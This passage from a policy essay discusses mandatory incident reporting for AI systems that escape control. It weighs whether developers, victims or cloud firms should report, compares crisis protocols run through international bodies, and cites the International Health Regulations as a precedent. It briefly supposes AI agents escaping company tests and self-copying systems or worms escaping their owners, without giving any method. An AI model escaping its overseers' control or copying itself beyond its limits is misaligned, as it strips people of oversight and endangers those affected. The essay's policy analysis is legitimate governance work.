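The choice of who must report matters just as much. A duty on AI developers would cover agents that escape from a company's tests, but it would produce no reports when a criminal releases a worm built on an open-weight model. The developer would have nothing to report, and the criminal would be unlikely to come forward. Victims and cloud companies would have to report instead, and they would need a way to report suspected AI involvement without having to prove it.

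Governments can pass such laws separately, but each would see only its own part of an outbreak. Chatham House argues that international organisations can use crisis protocols without waiting for a treaty, and suggests that a UN technology office could develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. This would be quick and would resemble how FIRST began, but it would share FIRST's limits because governments could still choose to keep quiet.

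Public health has a stronger arrangement in the legally binding International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox or SARS without first judging how serious it is. Gomez and colleagues cite this as the clearest precedent for their immediate triggers. A comparable rule for AI could require notice whenever a self-copying system escapes its owner's control. Gomez and colleagues would not exempt military systems from their criteria, although they expect defence agencies to handle such cases through their own channels. A binding rule that also included military systems would have covered an escape like Stuxnet's, so governments would probably try to narrow it.
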